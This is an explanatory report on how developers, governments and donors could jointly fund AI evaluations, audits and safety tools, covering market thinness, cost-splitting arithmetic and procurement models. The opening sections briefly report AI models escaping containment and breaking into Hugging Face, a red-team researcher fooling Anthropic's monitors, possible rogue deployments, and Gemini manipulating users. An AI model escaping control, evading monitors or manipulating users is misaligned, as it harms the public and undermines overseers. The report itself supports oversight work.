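# Pooled purchasing of AI evaluations, audits and safety tools

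## What is bought, who buys it, and why the market is thin

In pooled purchasing of AI safety products, several organisations jointly buy tests, audits or safety software for AI systems. The likely buyers are AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train and sell advanced AI models) and the governments that oversee them. The suppliers include evaluators, which are outside organisations that test AI systems or check how a developer runs them. Evaluators were relatively little known until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. CNBC (2026) reported that within weeks the leading developers were turning to a handful of small groups for help. Who should pay those groups, and how, is still unsettled.

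### Evaluations, audits and safety tooling

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Typically the evaluator gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. The developer is the main user of these tests. If a model proves very capable at biology or hacking, the developer can make it decline certain requests from the general public, or postpone the release. Governments and researchers mostly see the results in the "system card" that the developer publishes with a new model, which can give little detail about the method.

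An audit is an independent check of a developer's systems, safeguards and practices against stated claims or standards. The nearest thing to an industry-wide audit is the Frontier Risk Report, which the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic facts about how staff use them. One METR researcher worked for weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had also covered his notes. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one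 from an active investigation. The report is more a risk assessment than a check against a written standard. METR's separate review of Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research is closer to an audit in the accountant's sense, because METR was checking a written claim by the developer. The natural readers of audits are regulators, customers, the public and the developer's own management.

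Safety tooling is the software and methods people use to test, monitor, secure or explain AI systems. One example is Hawk, METR's open-source platform for running evaluations in the cloud at very large scale, which at least one government unit uses. Tooling can stay useful longer than the other products. A test of one model loses much of its value when the developer releases the next one, but a platform like Hawk can run next year's tests too. Adding a second user also costs the toolmaker little.

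### How money reaches evaluators

Developers pay for evaluations of their own models. LMArena (2026), a for-profit company that measures models by the preferences of millions of users, works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. It reported that its annualised run rate passed $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after it launched its evaluation service. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, says in *Funders*, its list of donors and clients, that it has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI and developed FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, for OpenAI. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit mainly into its public research.

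The sums became much larger in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would supply embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They will test models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave in line with human values. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. These figures are spending forecasts, not a contract price, though Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its contributions. The deal is non-exclusive, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes, so a rival developer could hire the same supplier.

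METR, by contrast, took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, though it assigned two employees and a contractor to the work. It also planned to use its own money for its part in Anthropic's embedded evaluation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that work on that evaluation has begun. Developers do, however, give METR large quantities of free tokens, the units in which they bill for the use of their models. METR has disclosed that these tokens and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

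Governments both buy evaluations and make their own. The UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Epoch has consulted for the same office and for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, as the first outside evaluator with authority to assess models on its behalf. The Department of Defense had picked the same company a year earlier for a one-year contract to work out how to test its language models, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Since then the US government has also expanded its own testing. Claims Journal (2026) reported in May that a federal centre had signed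 new agreements to evaluate companies' models, although Congress had not yet established the centre in law and its previous director had lost the job within days of starting. An evaluator planning several years ahead would find it hard to rely on such a customer.

Companies that deploy someone else's AI model in their own business mostly need to know whether it is good at a particular job. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, and LMArena sells to enterprises as well as developers, with an emphasis on fields such as law, medicine and software engineering. Companies that deploy AI are not obvious customers for a test of whether a model would help somebody make a bioweapon. The harm would fall on strangers, so a law firm choosing an AI assistant for its staff has little reason to pay for such a test.

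Philanthropic funders fill much of that gap. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a collaborative of donors housed at the nonprofit TED, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND. According to RAND (2024), the money was meant to develop tools that all frontier developers could use to test their systems before release, and to share the methods so that newer organisations could enter the field more cheaply. Epoch's largest listed donor, Coefficient Giving, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, nearly as much as its earlier listed grants to Epoch combined ($25.1 million). Some donors pay for tests that a regulator needs. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable grants, says the European AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, and has put $500,000 into manipulation tests that the nonprofit FAR.AI is developing for the office's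 consortium.

### The sector in late 2026

Funding for AI evaluation organizations has recently grown faster than their staff. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors may pay out the commitments over several years, so the comparison somewhat overstates the growth, but the increase is still large. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. LMArena raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

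The investors' money in those figures went to firms that mainly measure how well models perform for their users, while METR, which studies whether developers might lose control of their systems, relies on donations. Andrew Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed verification bodies.

Those organisations may soon have more work than they can take on. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary document. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. CNBC noted that the wider push for outside evaluators had not settled how they would be funded,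 what access they would have or to whom they would report. If each signatory now searches separately, six very rich companies will be bidding for the same small pool of specialists.

### Why buyers ask for less than the work is worth

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* attributes the shortage of assurance, its umbrella term for independent checks on AI systems, mainly to weak demand. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that convenes companies and civil-society groups, argues that organisations buy assurance when regulation, liability or market expectations push them to, and that demand today does not reflect the value of assurance. Few laws yet require organisations to hire an outside evaluator, so demand depends heavily on liability and customers.

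Other causes in the report reinforce one another. Buyers will want more assurance as its quality improves, but suppliers with few orders have few resources to improve it. Many buyers also underestimate the risks of AI or don't see how an independent check could help. Assurers often lack access to the systems, components and documents they need for a meaningful evaluation, which makes some of their services less valuable. Partnership on AI expects customers who insist on assured AI to help improve this access, but acknowledges that governments may have to act more directly.

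Insurance could help the market grow, because insurers that cover AI risks have a motive to demand proof of safety. Partnership on AI is cautious about this because insurers need a more developed assurance sector before they can price the risk, so each industry is partly waiting for the other. It also expects insurance to address mainly legal liability, which leaves out whole categories of AI risk.

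The market is also thin because evaluations benefit others besides the buyer, so a buyer who weighs only its own gain will buy too few. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request when a user made it directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge was arguing for a grant, so its account is not neutral, but it is plausible that one organisation's testing benefits the developer, its users and the public. When Anthropic launched an earlier programme to fund outside evaluations, The Stack observed that it was unclear how the company would share the best of them with the rest of the industry.

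Evaluators also have a weak bargaining position. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, but SecureBio got only four and narrowed its test as a result. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard on working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls the funding of assessors brittle because many are small enough that regular contracts from a single AI company can make them dependent on it.

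METR's experience suggests that skilled people are at least as scarce as funds. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the UK safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably already had some contact with the AI companies, so a buyer who insists on both expertise and independence has few candidates. A sudden rise in spending could therefore go into higher salaries for the same researchers. Steady orders over several years might help more, because they would give a new supplier reason to train people who are not yet in the field.

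### From separate purchases to a pool

Anthropic, one of the largest buyers, acknowledged in its September post on Accenture that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and added: "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources." It said it was paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* also reported. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) had already stated that a mature ecosystem of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and recommended government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay financially independent of any given developer. It also suggested a common industry fund and money for organisations trying to become evaluators.

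The framework's passages on evaluators set no contribution and name no manager for such a fund, so this is a principle, not yet a scheme. They also raise the possibility that a government agency might one day do the evaluating itself and replace the outside market, which would hurt suppliers. Support for pooling extends beyond Anthropic. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she compares the alternative to the bond market before 2008, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

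In a pooled purchase, several buyers combine their money, orders or requirements. Her proposal and Anthropic's are both about combining money.

When buyers share money, they pay into one fund, which pays the supplier. Koivula and Tlaie cite a precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. The Audacious Project also pools money, but its members are donors who do not themselves use what they pay for.

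With shared orders, buyers place or promise their orders together, but each signs its own contract and pays its own bill. If five developers each need four biology tests a year, an evaluator that knows in January that all 20 are coming can hire a permanent team. If it instead hears from the developers one at a time, two weeks before each release, it has to improvise every time.

Buyers with shared requirements all ask for the same thing, though they may choose different suppliers and pay different prices. AEF-1 is a standard on the suppliers' side, adopted by evaluators, and developers remain free to offer less. If developers and government agencies wrote its 20 business days into every contract, an organisation like SecureBio would no longer have to bargain for them on its own. The six signatories of the White House Accord made a common promise, but it specifies neither a test nor a length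 of time, so an evaluator could not yet quote a price for it.

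## Deciding whether a joint purchase would help

A useful safety tool can be unavailable for any of four reasons. It may cost more to build than any single buyer would gain from it. Buyers may be unable to tell a good version from a bad one. Evaluators may lack the access to AI models they need to build or run it. Or nobody may yet know how to make it work. Pooled money solves the cost problem and helps buyers judge quality, but it does little to provide access or fill gaps in the science. A group that doesn't first identify why the tool is unavailable could raise a lot of money and still not get it.

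### When no single buyer can cover the cost

Suppose a suite of tests for dangerous biological capabilities costs $10 million to build and almost nothing to copy, and each of ten buyers would gain $2 million from it. A buyer who paid for the suite alone would lose $8 million, so nobody buys it, even though their combined gain would be $20 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $1 million and is left with a net gain of $1 million. With n buyers who each gain v, a joint purchase makes sense when the fixed cost F is more than one buyer's gain but less than their combined gain (v < F < nv).

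If one buyer gained $12 million, it could pay for the suite itself and perhaps give it away. Volvo did something similar when it waived its patent rights on the three-point seatbelt, which one of its engineers designed in 1959. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, uses the example in its 2025 report on AI assurance, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. If the ten buyers gained only $800,000 each, a pool would spread a $2 million loss among them. The group also needs enough members. Five would only break even, and six would each pay about $1.67 million, which leaves little margin if one of them uses the suite without paying.

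Ordinary software companies with similar costs raise money, build the product and sell it without buyer groups. A joint purchase is worth the trouble when a supplier can't count on enough sales to cover its costs. That is more likely for a bioweapons test with perhaps ten possible customers than for a legal benchmark that thousands of law firms might use.

A joint purchase saves little on audits of individual developers, because most of the work has to be done separately for each one. Say an audit costs $2 million, of which $200,000 pays for methods that the auditor could reuse elsewhere. The rest pays for interviewing that developer's staff, reading its records and testing its safeguards. Ten separate audits cost $20 million. If the ten developers share the methods, the total falls to $18.2 million, a saving of only 9%, and most of the work has to be repeated the following year. The findings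 don't transfer either, since a reader learns little about Meta's security from an audit of Google's.

An audit's conclusions may also become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The paper recommends periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fast. Developers could share the cost of the monitoring software much more easily than the cost of the reviews.

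### When money is not the main obstacle

Buyers can save money by judging quality together. If a proper trial of a test suite costs $500,000, ten buyers who each run one spend $5 million to learn roughly the same thing. One shared trial would be enough, provided that somebody can recognise a good suite. Computer Weekly reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute found no universally accepted standards for assessing AI systems and no consensus on who should set them. Interviewees from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to do it. If the group chooses a bad suite, all ten buyers will be relying on it.

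Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. A buyer group could commission these assessments. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A buyer group could not set this up alone, because the government would have to approve the nonprofit's standards.

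A purchasing group's access to AI models depends on who joins. Governments and foundations with $50 million still can't test an unreleased model if its developer refuses, but a developer that joins the group can contribute access as well as money. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a public body could negotiate adequate access on the evaluators' behalf. That would address the problem directly, probably for less than the price of a new tool.

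Joining a group does not guarantee control over the testing either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test AI models. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show that it ran a model. The authors acknowledge that this does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

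Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own evaluations but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. A smaller buyer would therefore benefit from asking, before it pays, who will run the shared tool and who could take it away.

Missing science is the hardest of the four problems to solve through purchasing. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best of current practice. The next requires more nonpublic information and less reliance on the company's own statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Buyers who ordered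 an audit at either of those levels today would be paying for research, some of which would probably fail.

### Five products compared

The same reasoning gives a rough ranking of the products that a group might buy.

| Product | What buyers can share | What each buyer still pays for | Fit for pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test suites | Nearly all the cost of building and updating | Running the tests | Very good |
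| Monitoring software | The core code | Fitting it to its own systems | Good |
| Standing evaluator capacity | A permanent team | The team's time on its own models | Good, if release dates differ |
| Interpretability tools | Basic research | Adapting the tools to its own models | Poor for now |
| Firm-specific audits | Methods and templates | Nearly everything else | Poor |

Test suites come first, but a developer that holds the questions could train its models on them, even by accident, so an evaluator may have to keep the suite on the group's behalf. Monitoring software is less risky to share but needs more tailoring, since each developer would still have to decide what it should watch, such as the notes that Anthropic's monitors missed.

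Standing capacity means evaluators who stay employed between jobs. Each evaluator can do only one job at a time, so sharing a team saves money by reducing its idle time. If five developers each need a biology team for ten weeks a year, five separate teams would each be idle for most of the year, while one shared team would have 50 weeks of work. But if two developers release models in the same month, one has to wait or go without.

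Interpretability tools, which help researchers see what is happening inside a model, could be very valuable. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some risks, such as deception, are difficult to assess without examining a model's inner workings. But these tools need deep access and further research, so a pool would face the two problems that money does least to fix. Firm-specific audits rank last on cost alone, but a common fund might still pay for them to keep auditors independent.

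### Grants and government testing

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop an evaluation. A government institute can do all the work itself, which offers independence, security and access to classified information but uses a lot of resources and does nothing for outside suppliers. It can work with contractors, who bring specialist knowledge but require more coordination. Either the institute or an AI company can give grants to outside organisations. Or the AI company can develop the evaluation itself, in which case it usually has plenty of expertise but also an interest in a favourable result.

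They suggest choosing in two steps. The first is to find out who can do the work, given the expertise, money, security clearances and model access it requires. The second is to ask which of those candidates would be quickest, which are independent enough, and whether a public body could tell if the finished evaluation didn't work.

They recommend that governments develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the work may need classified information and extensive access to the model. They would fund several outside teams to study whether a model helps people misuse unclassified biological knowledge, and perhaps also require developers to produce evaluations that others can verify. They recommend the same approach for tests of cyber misuse that need only ordinary access to a model.

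In-house testing is better than a joint purchase when the material is classified, or when the test is urgent and a government team could start soonest. Such a team may already have the necessary access. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements cover testing before public release, and a new buyer group might spend months negotiating similar access. In-house testing depends on one public budget, however, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn that government institutes could become a single point of failure if their funding falls.

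Grants are better than a joint purchase when nobody can yet describe the finished tool. A funder can back five research teams with different ideas and accept that four will fail, and outside teams can check each other's results. However, quality is harder to control because the funder may know little about how a grantee built its evaluation. Once one approach works and several organisations want the same version of it, a joint purchase gives them more control over what they get.

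### Insurance

As a precedent for AI, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to cyber insurance, where insurers reduce premiums for companies with good security and may refuse to cover those without it. They write the value of an AI investment to a company as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the average expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible outcomes and λ the company's dislike of risk. Insurance narrows the spread in exchange for a fixed premium. A company that can lower its premium by passing a safety test has a reason to pay for the test. But E(X) counts only the company's own returns, so harm to strangers enters the calculation only if somebody can make the company pay for it.

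Tomei and colleagues also describe owners of commercial property who installed new roofs to negotiate better insurance rates. Roofs were already for sale, and insurers knew that a new one reduced losses. Neither is true of many AI safety tools. The weaknesses of AI systems are hard to assess because their inner workings are hard to inspect. Many companies also build on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims in several industries at once.

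Insurance is the better choice when the tool exists, losses are common enough to price, and the victims can claim compensation. An AI assistant that occasionally gives customers wrong information about refunds would meet these conditions, but a model that escapes its developer's control would be much harder to insure.

### Legal mandates

A legal mandate also covers developers that would never join a buyer group. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

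Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment may not depend on the results. The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take only limited notes. The Act therefore compels access, which pooled money can't do. But the auditor only checks compliance with the Act's rules, including whether the developer follows the safety framework it wrote. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the duty covers, and up to $3 million for each later one.

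Legislators and industry disagreed about whether the audit market was ready. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without established national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Accountants can probably check records and internal controls, but qualified researchers are scarce, so it is less clear who would check the technical claims.

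The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar weakness. The code is voluntary, according to the research centre CSET, but the European Commission says developers of the most advanced models can rely on its safety chapter to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They may also proceed without outside evaluators if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. That exception could apply often while evaluators are scarce.

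A mandate works better than a joint purchase when suppliers already offer a good service but developers prefer not to buy it, or when the work is specific to each firm. A mandate is a poor way to obtain a tool that doesn't exist. The two can also be combined. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not list any for AI. Before 2028, the developers it covers could jointly pay for a common audit method, and each could then hire its own auditor to apply it.

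## Forming a buyer group and sharing the cost

Buyers who agree that a joint purchase makes sense must still decide who may join, who does the work, how to split the bill, who owns the result and what happens when a member leaves. Hospitals, cities and other public bodies have long dealt with these questions when buying ordinary supplies together. The groups for AI are newer and mostly share documents or give grants.

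### Five ways to buy together

In *Implications of a Classification of Forms of Cooperative Purchasing*, Schotanus and Telgen studied 15 purchasing groups in the Dutch public sector. They sorted the groups into five forms, based on how much work each member has to do and how many different activities the group takes on, and named the forms after road transport.

In "hitchhiking", one large organisation signs a contract to its own specification and lets smaller ones use it. The city of Groningen has done this for local governments in three provinces for more than two decades. The smaller governments don't have to run their own tender, but they usually can't influence the specification or the choice of supplier.

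In a "bus ride", an outside body negotiates contracts for anyone who wants to use them, usually for a small fee. For example, the North Central Texas Council of Governments awarded a contract to Darwin AI, which sells software for managing how local governments use AI. Darwin AI (2026) announced in June that public agencies in Texas could buy the software through this contract without running their own tender.

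In a "carpool", each member buys a different product for the whole group. Some of the 25 Dutch regional police forces did this for services such as cleaning, and found it difficult when a partner was not very good at purchasing.

A "convoy" is a single large project in which the members agree on one specification and one supplier. An "F1 team" runs such projects repeatedly. Managers from each member meet regularly in a steering committee, and joint project groups do the work. Most F1 teams share a supplier, but each member signs its own contract.

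A convoy, in which buyers group together for a single purchase, would suit a test suite that nobody has built yet, because there is no existing contract to join. If the buyers also want to update the suite every year, they would need something closer to an F1 team, a group that keeps working together. Both take a lot of staff time. In the Dutch convoy OT2000, 311 public organisations bought telephone services together and saved an average of 18% on the price. But a small number of them, mostly near The Hague, ran the tender and bore most of the coordination costs, and organisations further away got worse service. Some participants thought the project was quite successful, while others thought it had hardly succeeded or had failed.

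### The hitchhikers' dilemma

Large organisations often gain little by letting smaller ones use their contracts. They already get good prices, and they have to spend time persuading the supplier to accept the extra customers. Schotanus and Telgen call this the hitchhikers' dilemma. They quote a manager at a large company whose own costs stayed the same while its consortium cut the other members' costs by 10%. They propose giving the large member some of the small members' savings. Groningen instead charges its suppliers a small fee to cover its expenses, which amount to about half a full-time job.

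The dilemma could be worse for AI evaluations because skilled evaluators are scarce. If Anthropic let five smaller developers use its contract with Accenture, it might have to wait longer for its own tests. It would probably want a fee, priority access to the evaluators, or both. A government institute might be more willing to share a contract, since it doesn't compete with the other users and wants more models tested.

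### Free riding and conditional pledges

Unlike a hitchhiker, which pays for what it uses, a free rider uses the product without paying. In the earlier example of a $10 million test suite, ten buyers who each value it at $2 million gain $1 million each if they split the cost equally. If one stays out and the group publishes the suite anyway, the other nine pay about $1.11 million each and gain about $890,000, while the one that stayed out gains the full $2 million.

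Every buyer can do this calculation, so several may stay out. If fewer than five pay, the purchase fails and none of the ten buyers benefits. Four payers, for example, would each have to spend $2.5 million on something worth $2 million to them.

One solution is a pledge that binds only once enough buyers have signed. Suppose all ten must sign. If the other nine have signed, the last buyer gains $1 million by signing and nothing by refusing. If any other buyer refuses, the pledge lapses and those who signed pay nothing. So no buyer can do better by refusing, provided it really values the suite at $2 million and can't get a better deal by holding out.

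A buyer could often get a better deal, though. If the purchase needs all ten buyers, one can announce that it will pay only $200,000. The other nine would still gain by giving in, since each of their shares would rise only to about $1.09 million. One slow legal department could also stop the whole purchase.

With a threshold of six, the deal is harder to block, but staying out becomes tempting again. Six signers would gain only about $330,000 each, while the other four would gain $2 million each. A buyer who expects exactly five others to sign does better by joining, but one who expects six or more to sign does better by staying out. Each buyer therefore has a reason to wait and see what the others do.

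The group can reduce this temptation by charging latecomers more. If the threshold is eight buyers, each founder pays $1.25 million. Anyone who joins later pays $1.5 million, which the group divides among the founders as a refund. If two more buyers join, each founder's cost falls to $875,000. Joining early is then better than joining late, but only if the group can withhold the suite from buyers who never pay.

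If the group withholds a safety test from developers that refuse to pay, a developer might release its model without running the test and put the public at risk. A reasonable compromise might be to let everyone use an old version and reserve updates and technical help for members. Each pledge should also state a maximum payment, because nobody knows exactly what a new tool will cost. For a tool expected to cost $10 million, ten pledges capped at $1.5 million each could cover an overrun of up to 50%.

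### Dividing the bill

Equal shares are simple, but the members of an AI buyer group could differ enormously in size. Suppose two of the ten buyers are large developers with $20 billion each in annual revenue, and the other eight have $1.25 billion each. Each large developer runs the suite 30 times a year, and each of the others runs it five times. The group could then split the $10 million in three ways.

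| Basis for the shares | Each large developer pays | Each smaller buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $1 million | $1 million |
| Revenue | $4 million | $250,000 |
| Usage | $3 million | $500,000 |

If the suite is worth $2 million to every buyer, the large developers would refuse to split the cost by revenue or usage. Revenue-based shares make sense only when larger companies gain more from the tool. This is plausible for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, which has more to lose from a dangerous model. Government agencies have no comparable revenue, so the group would have to base their shares on their budgets or negotiate them.

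With usage-based shares, a developer would pay $100,000 for each run, although an extra run costs almost nothing, so it might test its models less often. The supplier also needs most of the money before anyone has used the tool.

Schotanus and Telgen say that steering-committee groups often divide costs and work either equally or in proportion, and they consider equal division fairer and more stable in the long run. They studied public bodies with similar needs that hardly competed with one another, so their conclusion may not hold for a group that includes both OpenAI and a small national institute.

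A fixed fee with two bands, based on developer size, would probably work better. If the large developers paid $1.8 million each and the others $800,000, the group would raise exactly $10 million and every member would still gain. Members could pay separately for the cost of running the tests. The group could also deduct the value of a member's staff time from its fee, which would compensate whoever runs the tender and so ease the hitchhikers' dilemma.

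### Members, votes, ownership and exit

A buyer group has to keep suppliers out of its purchasing decisions. The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly US public agencies, lets companies take part in most of its work but not in anything that may involve procurement. According to the City of San José's *Join the Coalition*, this protects companies from disqualification in later tenders. The role of AI developers would be harder to decide, because they would both pay for the tests and sell the models being tested. Competition law also limits what rival developers may agree among themselves.

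The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has stricter entry rules. According to its *Membership* page, a firm must provide evidence that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and have a record of commitment to safety. Those rules suit an association of leading developers, but a buyer group that copied them would exclude most of the governments and smaller companies that could share the cost.

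Groups also need somebody to do the daily work. Schotanus, Bakker and colleagues (2007), in *Cooperative Purchasing Micro-Evolutions*, followed three groups that had each lasted at least five years:

- About 50 healthcare organisations in the UK had a board and a chief executive. Members invested money against a promised return, which they set out in a service agreement.
- Five Dutch municipalities had a steering committee and a part-time manager.
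- Fifteen German research centres bought electricity under a leader who rotated among them. They completed three tenders, then disbanded after five years because of problems with a supplier during the next selection.

Three cases are too few to show that rotating leadership was to blame. But a new test suite could take years to develop, and its supplier would need the same point of contact throughout, so a paid manager seems worth the money. Harland, Patrucco and colleagues surveyed practitioners in public purchasing. In *Collaborative Public Procurement*, they distinguish a group's coordinator and leader from its technical adviser. An AI group might struggle most to find the adviser, because the people best able to judge a test often work for the evaluators or the developers.

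Many purchasing groups begin informally and write rules later. This would be risky for AI developers, who compete with each other and face large financial and legal risks. Schotanus and Telgen conclude that a group needs more formality when either is true of its members.

If votes were proportional to contributions under the revenue-based rule, the two large developers would have 80% of the votes and could choose the test for their own models. If each member had one vote, the eight smaller buyers could choose a test that neither large developer was willing to run. The group could stop either side from overruling the other by requiring a majority of both members and contributions, but this would risk deadlock.

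Who should own a jointly purchased product depends on what it is. Monitoring software can be open source, so that anyone may inspect, use and change the code. The questions in a dangerous-capability test have to stay secret, so the evaluator may need to own the test. In that case, members should have a permanent right to use the version they paid for. They should also arrange for a third party to hold a copy in case the evaluator closes.

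Members need a way to leave, but the supplier needs to know it will get paid. Schotanus and colleagues note that mature groups sometimes require members to buy through the group, and that members may withdraw because they have lost too much control. Suppose ten members each owe two payments of $500,000, and two leave after the first. The other eight would each have to pay another $125,000 to cover the missing payments. A fair rule might let members leave at the end of a project stage, but they would get no refund and would still be liable for work the group has already ordered.

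### Public buyers share documents and contracts

None of the AI groups described here appears to have jointly ordered a safety tool. The GovAI Coalition has by far the most members. Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reported that about 50 agencies joined its first video call in November 2023, and that by April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies.

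The Coalition's best-known product is the AI FactSheet, a form on which a vendor describes its system, including the training data and how the vendor updates the system. The Coalition also wrote standard contract clauses that require vendors to complete the form and keep it accurate (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) reports that agencies had struggled to obtain FactSheets on their own but had more success as a group. The members are pooling requirements, which has cost them very little. Agencies outside the Coalition can use the documents too, and this free riding does little harm because a vendor that sees the same form everywhere has less reason to resist it.

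By August 2025, members had also submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, according to the GovAI Coalition (2025). An online hub lists contracts that other agencies may be able to use. Using one is hitchhiking, since another agency has already chosen the product and the supplier. The hub covers AI products in general, so an agency looking for an independent test of a chatbot might find only contracts for chatbots.

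Joint orders could follow. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, describes leading nearly 30 technology pilots for San Antonio. When her team added responsible-AI requirements to the city's purchases, it found that one city didn't have enough influence over vendors. She wants cities to put common performance standards into shared contracts. But in September 2025 she wrote that the Coalition's procurement committee was only "beginning to explore" this by identifying products that might suit a joint tender.

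The Coalition faces legal and financial obstacles. According to a GovAI Coalition question-and-answer document, Portland's procurement staff warned that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of rules on transparency and fairness to vendors. The Coalition also relies on volunteers, and San José Spotlight reported that some foundations were reluctant to fund it while it remained government-backed. San José's council therefore voted in April 2026 to turn it into an independent nonprofit. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation, equal to 1.5% of the cost of the $10 million test suite, is meant to pay for the change.

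Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* reports that, under the new structure, board members will serve as individuals and no city will have a reserved seat. This is sensible for a group that writes templates, but a government that had put $1 million into a joint purchase would probably want a representative who answered to it. The Coalition also plans to raise money from private sponsors, and it would need to keep any sponsor that sells AI out of purchasing decisions.

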